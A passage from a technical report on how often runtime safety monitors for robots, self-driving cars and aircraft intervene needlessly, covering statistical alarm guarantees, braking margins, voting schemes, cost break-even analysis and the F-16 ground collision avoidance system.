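The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with evidence *M* = 1 and multiplies it by 1 + *λδ* after each step, where *δ* is the change in *B* during the step and *λ* is a nonnegative stake that the monitor sets before the step, based on earlier changes. If the certificate is valid, *δ* is zero or negative on average, so no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of *M* ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor alarms when *M* reaches 20.

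The limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole episode, however often the monitor checks and whenever the episode stops, so there is no need to multiply a per-check probability by thousands of correlated checks. But the evidence value resets to 1 at the start of each episode, so the limit applies to each episode separately. To hold the chance of any false alarm to 5% over 1,000 episodes, an operator could divide the 5% equally among them, which raises the alarm level from 20 to 20,000 and delays detection.

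The experiments with valid certificates used two simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states for each and 1,000 runs of 400 steps from every state. The guaranteed limit on the share of runs with an alarm was 5%. On one system the monitor never alarmed. On the other, the worst starting state led to alarms in 0.9% of runs. Starting with a high alarm level and lowering it during the episode reduced this worst rate to 0.1%. Starting with a low level, to catch problems early, raised it to 3.5% and weakened the guarantee from 5% to 13.6%.

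The paper then tested the monitor on a robot arm under a learned policy, with faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant force on the hand. An alarm locked the arm's joints, which reduced the number of faulty runs that left the safe region from 83 to 19 out of 180. Some of those 19 left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. No fault-free run caused an alarm, although the settings allowed a false-alarm rate of up to about 27% per episode.

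These numbers also show how a statistical false alarm differs from a nuisance intervention. The monitor alarmed in 137 of the faulty runs, so at least 54 alarms stopped an arm that would have stayed inside the region for the rest of the run. If leaving the region is the harm, those 54 were nuisance interventions judged by outcome. None of them counts against the guarantee, which covers alarms only while the certificate is valid. However, the arm rarely completed its task in these runs, succeeding in 12 of the 180 without the stop and in ten with it.

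### Where to count

The number of nuisance interventions a developer finds depends on where the monitor runs during the test. In shadow mode, the monitor runs in a real vehicle and records when it would have intervened, but it is not connected to the brakes.

| Setting | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline dataset | False alarms on recorded runs that ended well | The effects of the fallback; situations nobody recorded |
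| Simulation | Outcomes with and without the intervention | Sensor faults and behaviour missing from the model; how often each situation occurs |
| Shadow mode | Would-be interventions per real hour or kilometre | The effects of the fallback; the outcome whenever a driver steps in |
| Live operation | Actual interventions and their consequences | What would have happened without them |

Offline datasets are inexpensive and let developers compare monitors on identical inputs, but they can be too small or unrepresentative to give a reliable rate. The surgical-robot study tested its detector on recordings of four tasks, with 20 successful runs for each. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in a task's 20 successful runs, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate for that task would be 14% of runs. The recordings also contained 320 failures and only 80 successes, so the share of alarms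 that were correct would be far higher than in service, where failures should be rare.

Simulation can supply as many hours as a developer's budget allows, but it can also contain patterns that make a monitor look better than it is. In the simulated robot tasks of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failed runs ended when the time limit expired, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated them perfectly from the successful runs. They also drew the test runs for the simpler monitors from the same basic tasks as the calibration runs, and they caution that the measured false-alarm rates may not hold for new tasks.

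Shadow mode, in which the monitor records when it would have intervened but does not act, is the most practical way to collect 30,000 hours. A thousand cars that each drive an hour a day would do it in a month, and the data would include false detections from real sensors. Shadow mode also helps show whether an intervention was needed, because the car drives on and the recording shows what followed. But if a person is driving, the monitor may not face the same situations as it would with the learned policy, which might have approached the same junction faster or closer to the kerb. If the driver brakes just after the monitor would have, the recording can't show whether the policy would have handled the situation safely. The count may also be too high, because a real intervention would have stopped the car, whereas a monitor in shadow mode can raise several alarms for the same parked lorry.

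Only live operation shows how an intervention affects the passengers and the traffic behind. But when the monitor intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not. Live operation can also bias the count of hours driven. Drivers who experience the most needless stops have the most reason to switch the monitor off, and the hours they then drive without it are not counted, so the measured rate of nuisance interventions is too low.

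### When conditions change

A calibrated threshold is a fixed number taken from past scores. Suppose the highest score in each successful run follows a bell curve, and rain raises all of these scores by one standard deviation. Then 26% of the wet runs will cross the threshold that 5% of the dry runs crossed, although the policy succeeds in all of them and the monitor is working correctly. Exchangeability fails because a wet run is more likely than a dry one to rank at the top.

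*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists a changing environment, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as the ordinary causes, and concludes that conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment. Römer and colleagues' results fit this. Averaged over target rates with a mean of 5.5%, their two whole-run thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successful test runs. They had deliberately altered the task in most of the test runs, for example by resizing the blocks a robot had to stack. The alterations may not explain the whole gap, because Römer and colleagues also trained part of the detector on the calibration runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues likewise found realised rates above their calibration target.

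Anytime-valid monitoring also has this problem, because its false-alarm limit applies only while the certificate remains valid. In the same paper, a disturbance added to one simulated system after step 100 invalidated the certificate. The monitor then alarmed in 47% of a million runs, although none left the safe region. The alarms correctly indicated that the certificate no longer fitted the system, but a fallback triggered by them would have interrupted nearly half the runs unnecessarily. Retraining the certificate on the new data removed the alarms.

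A developer can measure the rate again during operation. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* does this for the error rate of image classifiers. Its method requests the correct labels for a random sample of recent inputs and adds a margin for sampling error to the observed rate. This gives an upper bound on the true rate, with a chosen probability that the bound holds throughout operation. The sample must be random because a sample of suspicious cases would distort the estimate.

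Applying this to nuisance interventions on a vehicle would be harder, because each label requires someone to judge what would have happened without the intervention. Rare events also take time to accumulate. If the rate rises from one per 10,000 hours to one per 1,000, a fleet of 100 cars, each driven eight hours a day, will go from one event every 12 or 13 days to almost one a day, and its operator should notice within a week or two. The owner of a single car driven an hour a day would wait almost three years, on average, for the first event at the higher rate.

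## How the design of the monitor sets the rate

Most changes to a monitor's settings that reduce nuisance interventions also make it miss more real dangers or respond to them later. The alarm threshold is the simplest example. Suppose a detector gives each situation a danger score. Harmless situations score 0 on average, dangerous ones score 3, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 raises an alarm in 5% of harmless situations and misses 9% of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to 2.33 cuts the false alarms to 1% but increases the misses to 25%. A better sensor that raised the average dangerous score to 4 would reduce the misses at that threshold to 5%.

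### Safety margins in a braking example

Margins protect against what the monitor cannot measure or predict exactly, such as the distance to the next car or how hard that car will brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a safety model for Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Under one of the model's rules, as described in Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the car brakes the moment the gap to the car in front falls below a minimum, and keeps braking until it has restored the gap or stopped.

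A simplified version of the minimum, which assumes that the car holds its speed until it starts to brake, is

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>f</sub>) + *e*.

Here *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* its reaction time and *b* its braking rate. The front car has speed *v*<sub>f</sub> and can brake at up to *b*<sub>f</sub>, and *e* is the largest error in the measured distance. In the example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), *ρ* is 0.5 seconds, *b* is 6 m/s², *b*<sub>f</sub> is 8 m/s² and the sensors are perfect.

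| Assumption | Gap below which the monitor brakes |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 18.3 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 28.3 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 23.3 m |
| Front car may be 1 m/s slower than measured | 20.8 m |
| Front car may be 1 m closer than measured | 19.3 m |
| All four changes together | 36.3 m |

With all four changes, the gap is almost twice as long. A policy that follows at 30 metres in steady traffic never triggers the first monitor, but it is always inside the last monitor's limit, so that monitor would brake even though nothing was wrong. Adding the margins also assumes that every worst case happens at once. If each occurred independently in 1% of situations, all four would coincide in one situation in 100 million.

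A margin that is too small causes missed interventions. Suppose the monitor assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, but the monitored car needs one second. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² when the gap is 18.3 metres, the monitored car will hit it at about 39 km/h.

Requiring several alarms in a row has the same effect as a longer reaction time. At ten checks a second, a rule of three consecutive alarms delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 4 metres. Keeping the same protection means adding 4 metres to the minimum gap, so the rule removes some spurious interventions but adds over-cautious ones. The response to a real obstacle can also be delayed by more than 0.2 seconds, because if each check has an independent 90% chance of detecting the obstacle, the chance that the first three all detect it is only 73%.

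### How far ahead to look

A longer prediction horizon gives the fallback more time to act, but the monitor also predicts more events that never happen. If a pedestrian 3 metres from the road walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, a one-second prediction leaves them on the pavement, but a three-second prediction puts them 1.5 metres into the road, so the monitor brakes even if they were going to stop at the kerb.

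A short horizon makes prediction easier but may leave too little time to act. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that predict whether a simulated car will hit a traffic cone. The monitor with a horizon of 50 simulation steps made no errors, but the paper suggests that 50 steps may be too few to avoid the crash.

In some monitors, a short horizon causes nuisance interventions instead. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that simulate the fallback from the current state and accept the state only if the simulation reaches a known safe condition within a fixed time. If that condition is a standstill and the simulation covers 2 seconds, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² passes the check only at speeds up to 12 m/s. Above that speed, the monitor would intervene even on an empty road. For the car to pass at 20 m/s, the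 simulation would have to cover about 3.3 seconds.

### Why guaranteed monitors intervene too often

A monitor is sound if it never misses a violation of its safety rule, as long as its assumptions hold. Because measurements don't reveal the machine's exact state, a sound monitor has to raise an alarm whenever any state consistent with them would break the rule. Every simplification in the calculation must also err towards an alarm, because an error in the other direction could hide a violation.

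Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1, so the permitted states form a square. A standard proof method finds an ellipse inside the square that the mass will not leave under the backup controller. By the formula in their example, the ellipse fills about 69% of the square. Some states outside the ellipse are also safe, but a monitor built on this proof intervenes before the mass can reach them.

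When probabilities are uncertain, the monitor can assume the worst ones that the data allow. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use the example of an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. Their monitor learns a range for the probability of each change in the situation and calculates the highest risk that those ranges permit. For instance, if the data put the risk of a conflict between 5% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%, the monitor raises an alarm. If more data narrow the range to between 8% and 12%, the alarm stops, even though the monitor still assumes the worst case. Skurka and colleagues prove that their learning procedure converges on the best model with continued refinement.

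A more precise calculation can also remove false alarms. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (September 2026), Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a simulated robot arm out of a forbidden region. The monitor uses a zonotope, a symmetric shape built from a centre point and a set of line segments, to represent all the joint angles that the measurements allow. Each new measurement adds segments, so the monitor must regularly replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it. Like a square drawn around a thin diagonal strip, the simpler shape includes extra space where the arm cannot be, and the monitor raises an alarm if that space touches the forbidden region.

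Monitors normally use one method of simplification throughout. Krsmanović and colleagues let the monitor choose among four at each step. It simulates the next few steps with different sequences of methods and picks the sequence that keeps the shape tightest. At one setting of the size limit, the best single method raised false alarms on 29.68% of events without a violation, and the worst on 62.11%. Choosing the best method for only the current step reduced the rate to 1.96%, and looking five steps ahead reduced it to 1.78%. A small neural network trained to imitate the search was much faster, but its false alarm rate was 5.08%. Using three such networks, with a short search whenever their choices differed, lowered the rate to 1.79%. No monitor missed a violation in about 700,000 events. The networks could choose only among sound methods, so a poor choice made the shape larger but did not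 make the monitor unsafe.

However, the 1.78% rate is per event, so at ten events a second it amounts to about 640 false alarms an hour, though many would come in runs. Krsmanović and colleagues measured false alarms against an otherwise identical monitor that never simplifies its shape, so the rate excludes any that the sensor error itself causes. The guarantee depends on the assumed limits on sensor error, so a sensor that drifts beyond them could still cause a missed intervention.

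### Monitors that learn from both errors

A monitor without a guarantee can aim to keep both errors low. Nesterini and colleagues used a program to search for short logical formulas that separate safe from unsafe driving, using only data that the car can observe. One formula requires the number of black pixels in the camera image to stay below 38 from a certain point in the run onward, because the car should not get too close to a dark object.

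The search minimises the share of safe runs that a formula wrongly flags plus the share of unsafe runs that it misses. It also penalises confident mistakes and adds a large penalty if a formula gets more than 70% of either group wrong. Without that last penalty, a formula that classifies every run as safe can score well, because unsafe runs are rare. The final monitor combines ten formulas and gives more weight to those that classify the run by a wide margin.

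In the first test, a car had to follow another past a box that could confuse its camera. The monitor caught an average of 53 of 69 unsafe runs and missed the other 23%. Of its alarms, 95% were correct, which means about three false alarms in 331 safe runs. Two of the three older methods in the comparison classified every run as safe and still scored 83% for accuracy.

The results with the traffic cones were more mixed. The monitor caught 96% of unsafe runs, but its average accuracy of 93% was slightly below the 94% it would have achieved by never raising an alarm. That is roughly 28 errors in 400 runs, nearly all of them false alarms. In both tests the monitor only classified completed runs, so the results do not show how its interventions would have changed the driving. The first test counted losing sight of the car in front as a violation, although Nesterini and colleagues say this is not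 necessarily a safety risk. Some of the alarms they scored as correct may therefore have been nuisance alarms.

A learned monitor can also reject its own doubtful predictions. *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues) trained networks to predict whether a machine could reach an unsafe state within a set time, and added a test that rejects predictions likely to be wrong. On average, the test missed only 1.4 of 49.4 wrong predictions, but it rejected between 3.46% and 9.88% of all predictions in the five case studies. If every rejection triggers the fallback, most of those interventions will be needless. Retraining the networks on the states where their predictions had been uncertain reduced the rejection rate to between 0.51% and 2.74%.

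### Switching, correcting and responding in steps

The form of the intervention affects both how often the monitor acts and how disruptive each intervention is. In the earlier example, a car approaches a wall with distance *d*, speed *v* and a maximum braking rate of 1. If the policy holds a speed of 4, a hard switch does nothing until *d* = 8 and then brakes fully. A safety filter starts earlier, by an amount that depends on a setting *α*. The filter commonly requires *h* = 2*d* − *v*² to fall no faster than *αh*, which limits the acceleration to *αh*/(2*v*) − 1. With *α* = 1 the filter starts to brake at *d* = 12, and with *α* = 4 it starts at *d* = 9.

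If the policy would have braked fully by itself at *d* = 10, the hard switch and the filter with *α* = 4 never intervene, but the filter with *α* = 1 makes a mild, needless correction between *d* = 12 and *d* = 10. A simple count of interventions therefore makes the gentlest design look the worst. Hobbs and colleagues measure the difference between the policy's command and the one the machine carries out. This measure gives small corrections little weight, and it can also be added up over time.

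*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares how different monitor designs perform when a car's main channel fails to detect an object or plans an unsafe path. The simplest design switched to a fallback planner whenever its safety channel predicted a collision, and the car could not continue its trip. Another combined the two channels' estimates of free space and used the more cautious result. With this design, the car could continue after detection errors, but not after the main planner produced an unsafe path. A third enforced Mobileye's rules as limits on the car's motion. In two tests with a pedestrian walking in the lane, the car failed to reach its destination because this design had no second planner to find a way round. Switching to the fallback and enforcing the limits also made the ride much less comfortable. These interventions responded to real errors, but a needless switch to the same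 fallback could also end a trip.

A monitor with a graded response intervenes more strongly when the evidence is stronger or the danger is greater. The zones around Nesti and colleagues' rover worked this way, as did the monitor with more information in the neighbouring-lane experiment, which released the throttle instead of braking. A weak first response to a real obstacle can use up distance the car needs to stop, so the monitor must still be able to brake fully in time.

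### Chattering

Chattering is the rapid alternation of control between the policy and the fallback. Mobileye's following rule can cause it because braking starts and ends at the same gap. Suppose the minimum gap is 18.3 metres and the policy would otherwise hold 18. The fallback brakes until the gap is 18.3 metres, the policy accelerates to close it, and the fallback brakes again. Noise in the distance measurement can also cause chattering when a policy keeps exactly to the minimum.

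The usual remedy is to set separate thresholds for starting and ending an override, as Nesti and colleagues did with their pendulum. If the fallback starts braking when the gap falls to 18.3 metres and keeps control until it reaches 22, control switches between the policy and the fallback less often, but each override lasts longer. The policy will still close the gap afterwards, so the alternation slows but doesn't stop. Stopping it requires a policy that keeps a larger gap.

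Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched monitors, which keep control until a specified release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return it as soon as the machine is back in the safe region. A strict release condition makes each nuisance intervention more disruptive. For example, a single false detection in the rover's innermost zone could keep it stopped until an operator acknowledged the stop. A loose condition may return control while the danger is still there. Developers can also set a minimum time between switches, or use a filter whose correction fades out gradually, so that control doesn't switch abruptly back and forth.

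### Mobileye's three channels

Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback scheme combines three channels to reduce both kinds of error. The Primary and the Fallback are complete driving systems that each plan a path. The Guardian only checks whether the Primary's path is safe and feasible. The car follows the Primary's path if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's path if not. A needless rejection can therefore cause little disruption, because the car continues on another valid path.

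For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, the scheme amounts to a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the LiDAR is the Fallback. If the camera and the radar agree, their answer stands; otherwise, the LiDAR decides. The scheme also works when the three systems propose three different lane shapes, which rules out a majority vote. The car follows a wrong path only if at least two of the three channels fail.

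The vote protects against needless braking and failure to brake in the same way, since one faulty sensor cannot cause either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that a similar vote reduces both missed objects and detections of objects that do not exist. It also refers to a separate top-level safety requirement on false-positive braking. However, Mobileye elsewhere defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, which would exclude a needless stop without a collision.

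According to Mobileye's slides, if each sensor errs with a probability of at most *ε* and the errors are independent, the vote's error probability is of the order of *ε*². If *ε* is 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's errors instead have a cause that misleads all three sensors, such as heavy spray, the vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often. The independence assumption matters more with better sensors. If *ε* is 0.01% and a tenth of the errors are still shared, the vote is wrong over 300 times as often as it would be if all errors were independent.

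Experiments have found that separately developed versions of software often fail on the same inputs, so designers need evidence that the channels fail independently. Learned channels may also share training data or parts of their perception. Voting works well against a false detection by a single sensor, but it does not prevent over-cautious interventions when all the channels apply the same overly wide margin, even if all three sensors are perfect. If each channel requires a gap of 36.3 metres, all three will vote to brake at 30 metres.

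### The policy's share of the rate

A nuisance rate describes a particular monitor and policy together, because the policy determines how often the car approaches the monitor's limits. In steady traffic, the monitor with the 36.3-metre limit never brakes if the policy follows at 40 metres and always brakes if it follows at 30. Small differences between the monitor's and the policy's measurements also affect the rate. Suppose the policy plans to pass a parked car with 1 metre to spare, and the monitor requires 0.8 metres. If the monitor overestimates the parked car's width by 0.3 metres on that side, it will reject the path.

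Developers can reduce such conflicts by giving the main controller the same limits as the monitor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, whose "Comfort Channel" accounts for safety constraints using combined data from all the sensors. The system switches to a fallback path only if the vehicle violates two or more constraints, each calculated from a single sensor channel. The main controller can therefore correct its driving before the fallback is needed.

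Training also affects how often the policy reaches the monitor's limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that some researchers keep a monitor active while a policy learns by trial and error, so that it can explore without causing accidents. The effect on later interventions depends on whether the policy is penalized for them during training. Suppose that braking late before a junction earns 2 points for saving time but causes a crash in 1% of approaches, and each crash loses 1,000 points. Without a monitor, late braking loses 8 points on average, so training favors braking early.

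If an active monitor prevents every crash by intervening in 10% of late approaches, with little loss of time, late braking gains almost 2 points and the policy has no incentive to avoid it. In 100 late approaches, the monitor would intervene ten times but prevent only one crash. The other nine are nuisance interventions when judged by outcome. A penalty of 30 points per intervention would subtract an average of 3 points per late approach, making early braking the better choice again. But if the penalty also applies to false alarms, the policy may learn to avoid harmless situations and become slower than it needs to be.

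Training without the monitor removes the incentive to depend on it, but the policy never learns the monitor's limits. It may settle on a following distance of 30 metres, which is safe on the roads it trained on but triggers the 36.3-metre monitor as soon as the two are combined. A developer can check for both problems by running the finished policy in simulation with the monitor on and then off. Many interventions with the monitor on and few crashes with it off suggest that the margins don't suit the policy. Many crashes with it off show that the policy depends on the monitor.

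## How high a rate is tolerable

A developer tuning a monitor's thresholds, margins and fallback has to decide what nuisance rate to aim for. One way to set a limit is to compare the harm that interventions prevent with the harm they cause. Another is to find out how many needless interventions people will tolerate before they switch the monitor off. A monitor can meet one of these limits and exceed the other.

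### Comparing harms

Suppose a monitor makes *r* nuisance interventions for every needed one. If a needed intervention averts harm *H* on average and a nuisance intervention causes harm *h*, the monitor does more good than harm as long as

*H* > *rh*.

The monitor that checked a car's situation ten times a second made 360 nuisance stops and 0.99 needed ones per 1,000 hours, so *r*, the ratio of nuisance to needed stops, is about 364. The monitor is worth having only if a nuisance stop does less than 1/364, or 0.27%, of the harm that a needed stop prevents.

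The harm values in the following table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. An averted collision would have caused 100 units of harm. A needless stop is harmful only when the car behind hits the stopped car, which causes 50 units of harm.

| Needless stops that cause a rear-end collision | Harm from 364 needless stops | Harm averted by one needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 |
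| 1 in 182 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 182 | 100 |

In the last row the monitor does more harm than good. Its harm and benefit would balance at 200 needless stops per needed one, which would require its false-alarm probability to fall from 1 in 100,000 checks to about 1 in 180,000. Even a small harm adds up when it is repeated this often. If each needless stop also jolted the passengers, and each jolt counted as a tenth of a unit of harm, 364 stops would add about 36 units to every row.

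If the false alarms come in runs of ten, as in the earlier example, *r* is only about 36, and the monitor does more good than harm even when one needless stop in 100 causes a collision.

The inequality compares a monitor with no monitor. To choose between two thresholds, a developer has to compare the nuisance interventions added by the lower one with the additional accidents it prevents. Suppose 1,000 harmless situations arise for every dangerous one, and a needless intervention does 1% of the harm that a needed one averts. With the detector whose danger scores followed two bell curves, a threshold of 2.33 produces 10 nuisance interventions and 0.75 needed ones for each dangerous situation. A threshold of 1.64 produces 50 and 0.91. Those are about 13 and 55 nuisance interventions per needed one, both well below the limit of 100. But lowering the threshold adds 40 nuisance interventions and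 only 0.16 needed ones, which is 250 for each extra accident prevented. The lower threshold is therefore the worse choice, even though it prevents more accidents and is still better than no monitor.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

In a simulator, researchers can estimate the value of an intervention by restoring an earlier state and trying something else. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had two learned policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, control a simulated robot arm in 1,562 attempts at handling tasks, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 time steps, and later ran 128,340 continuations from these saved states.

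From each state they tried letting the policy carry on. They also tried having the arm freeze, let go of anything it was holding, back away and then return control to the policy. They called a state recoverable if they estimated at least an even chance of success from it. In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 14 of the 66 failed attempts contained a recoverable state when the policy carried on, and 33 did when the arm first backed away. But with a version of the policy weakened by adding noise to its movements, backing away reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 51 to 41 out of 87. How useful an alarm is therefore depends on the fallback it triggers.

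For a third response, stopping the attempt and starting again, they calculated the cost directly. They set the cost of one reset at 1 and measured time in the same unit. The break-even rate is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the monitor can interrupt before it costs more than it saves:

*f*<sub>be</sub> = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *dc*(*T*<sub>f</sub> − *t*<sub>d</sub>) / (*Δ* + *C*), where *Δ* = 1 + *c*(*t*<sub>fa</sub> − *T*<sub>s</sub>).

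The values below come from the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, in which the monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of attempts that fail | 13.7% |
| *d* | Share of failures in which the monitor alarms | 87.9% |
| *c* | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 resets |
| *T*<sub>f</sub> | Average length of those failures | 220 steps |
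| *t*<sub>d</sub> | Average time of the alarm in those failures | Step 133 |
| *t*<sub>fa</sub> | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| *T*<sub>s</sub> | Average length of the falsely interrupted attempts, had they continued | 116 steps |
| *C* | Average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.297 resets |

Stopping a failing attempt at step 133 instead of step 220 saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. A false alarm adds one reset and a new attempt, minus the 54 steps that the interrupted attempt still needed, for a total of 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. The monitor detects 0.14 failures for every attempt that would succeed, so the break-even rate of false alarms is 1.01% of those successful attempts, or roughly 0.14/14.

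Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitor's threshold for a 5% nuisance rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms raised the average number of resets per completed task by 0.08, or 28%. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate would be only 2.8 to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5. The usual calibration target of 5% is above both ranges, so a monitor that met it exactly would still do more harm than good.

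A monitor modelled on *SAFE*, which reads the policy's internal activity, was good at telling failures from successes. But with a 5% target, it interrupted 26.5% of successful attempts and raised the cost of a completed task by half a reset. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 nearly broke even. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5%, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm in the test.

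With the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, interventions by the monitor modelled on *SAFE* reduced the loss, measured in resets per task, in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.04 resets per task, with a version that failed in 34% of its attempts. That version had about three times as many failures per success as in the main test. Having the arm back away instead of starting again cut the extra loss from false alarms and late alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13, but neither response clearly reduced the overall loss in the two main tests.

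These results come from a setting in which failure does little harm. The failed attempts all ended at the time limit, without damage or injury, so an early alarm could save only time. The researchers also chose the penalties. They varied the penalty for time tenfold, and the monitor in the table did more harm than good overall at every value, but they did not include a penalty for damage.

The tolerable rate rises quickly when failures cause damage that an alarm can prevent. If every failure also caused damage worth 0.6 resets, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the monitor in the table would break even at its actual rate of 7.25%. A robot that can break a costly part or injure someone could justify many more false alarms than one that only wastes time when it fails. The figure of 2 to 3% is therefore not a general limit, but operators willing to assign values to failures and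 resets can use the same calculation to find a limit for their own robot.

### The collision-avoidance system that pilots could switch off

The US Air Force had a strong economic case for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which recovered the unconscious student pilot's aircraft. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004 the Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control hit the ground, killing 24 people. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, describes on its website a study that estimated each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Even so, a general quoted by Air Force Materiel Command described the programme as a lesson in winning over "perhaps an unwilling customer".

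Existing terrain warnings could not help a pilot who was unconscious or too disoriented to tell which way was up. An automatic ground collision avoidance system can help in both cases, but only by taking the controls, sometimes from a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Its developers therefore ranked three requirements, which Lyons and colleagues give in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011) confirms that preventing a nuisance ranked above recovering the aircraft.

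A safety system's purpose can rank last among its priorities because needless interventions can defeat that purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction*, from a group that develops similar systems for light aircraft, explains that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. It adds that repeated needless pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot, creating a new danger. A sudden climb would also ruin a fighter pilot's low attack run.

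To turn the second requirement into a number, the developers had to find out when a pull-up stops being a nuisance. Earlier projects had used height above the ground, but 150 metres leaves plenty of time in level flight and almost none in a steep dive, so the Auto GCAS team used time instead. In the flight tests mentioned earlier, the pilots also rated their anxiety when they pulled up, so that the team could tell whether the pilots had acted sooner or later than they meant to. Whitcomb and colleagues also used a system that lets a disoriented pilot trigger the recovery by hand.

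The tests produced what the team called a nuisance budget, which is the time between the point where pilots would no longer consider a pull-up needless and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. For example, if pilots stop objecting 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the budget is 1.5 seconds. The budget has to cover errors in the terrain map, the predicted path and the aircraft's measured position. If covering those errors takes 2 seconds, the system must either pull up while pilots still consider it a nuisance or sometimes pull up too late. Under the ranking of the requirements, the system waits.

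Lyons and colleagues found that pilots wanted the recovery to be aggressive as well as timely. The harder the pull-up, the later the system can intervene. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and a constant 200 metres per second needs about 134 metres of height to level off at 5 g, the force that Auto GCAS uses, and about 513 metres at 2 g. The 2 g recovery would have to start nearly four seconds earlier, when many pilots would still be in full control of the dive.

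### What the pilots said and what the record shows

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base to find out why people trusted the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. Pilots became much more accepting once they no longer expected the system to interfere. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the familiar wings-level pull-up, and two arrows on the display that warn of an intervention by moving toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system takes over.

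The study is good evidence of what these pilots cared about but weaker evidence of how high a nuisance rate they would have tolerated, because it did not compare groups who had experienced different rates. Test pilots who have spent months with a new system may also judge it differently from pilots who find it already installed in their aircraft. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively, using the arrows to see how close to the ground they can go. A low nuisance rate could encourage this.

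Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, reports that the Air Force began fitting the system in autumn 2014. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, though the difference may only reflect when each page was written. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit the system to two of its jet types.

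It is as hard to establish that an intervention was a save as that it was a nuisance. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) describes three interventions on another fighter, the F-22. One of the system's developers counted one as a definite save, while the Air Force's safety centre counted all three.

None of these counts is a nuisance rate. Air Combat Command also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, but test pilots provoke pull-ups by flying at the ground. Those tests show that the recovery works, but they don't measure how often it interferes with ordinary flying. The record of saves does suggest that pilots have left the system on.

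### Replaying real flights in light aircraft

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) published a nuisance rate for light aircraft in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, a report sponsored by the FAA. They used recorded flights to test a system that NASA designed mainly for unmanned aircraft and adapted for small aeroplanes. Most aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed about once a second, and anyone with a receiver can record the signals. Hook and colleagues took recordings of Cessna 172s from around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County, estimated missing values such as the bank angle, and filled in the gaps between signals. They then fed the flights to the system and recorded each time it would have taken control.

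Over 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 hours, the system would have activated 6,757 times, an average of two activations per flight hour. It would have activated at least once in 34% of the segments. Most activations would have occurred near airports, where aircraft fly close to the ground during takeoff and landing.

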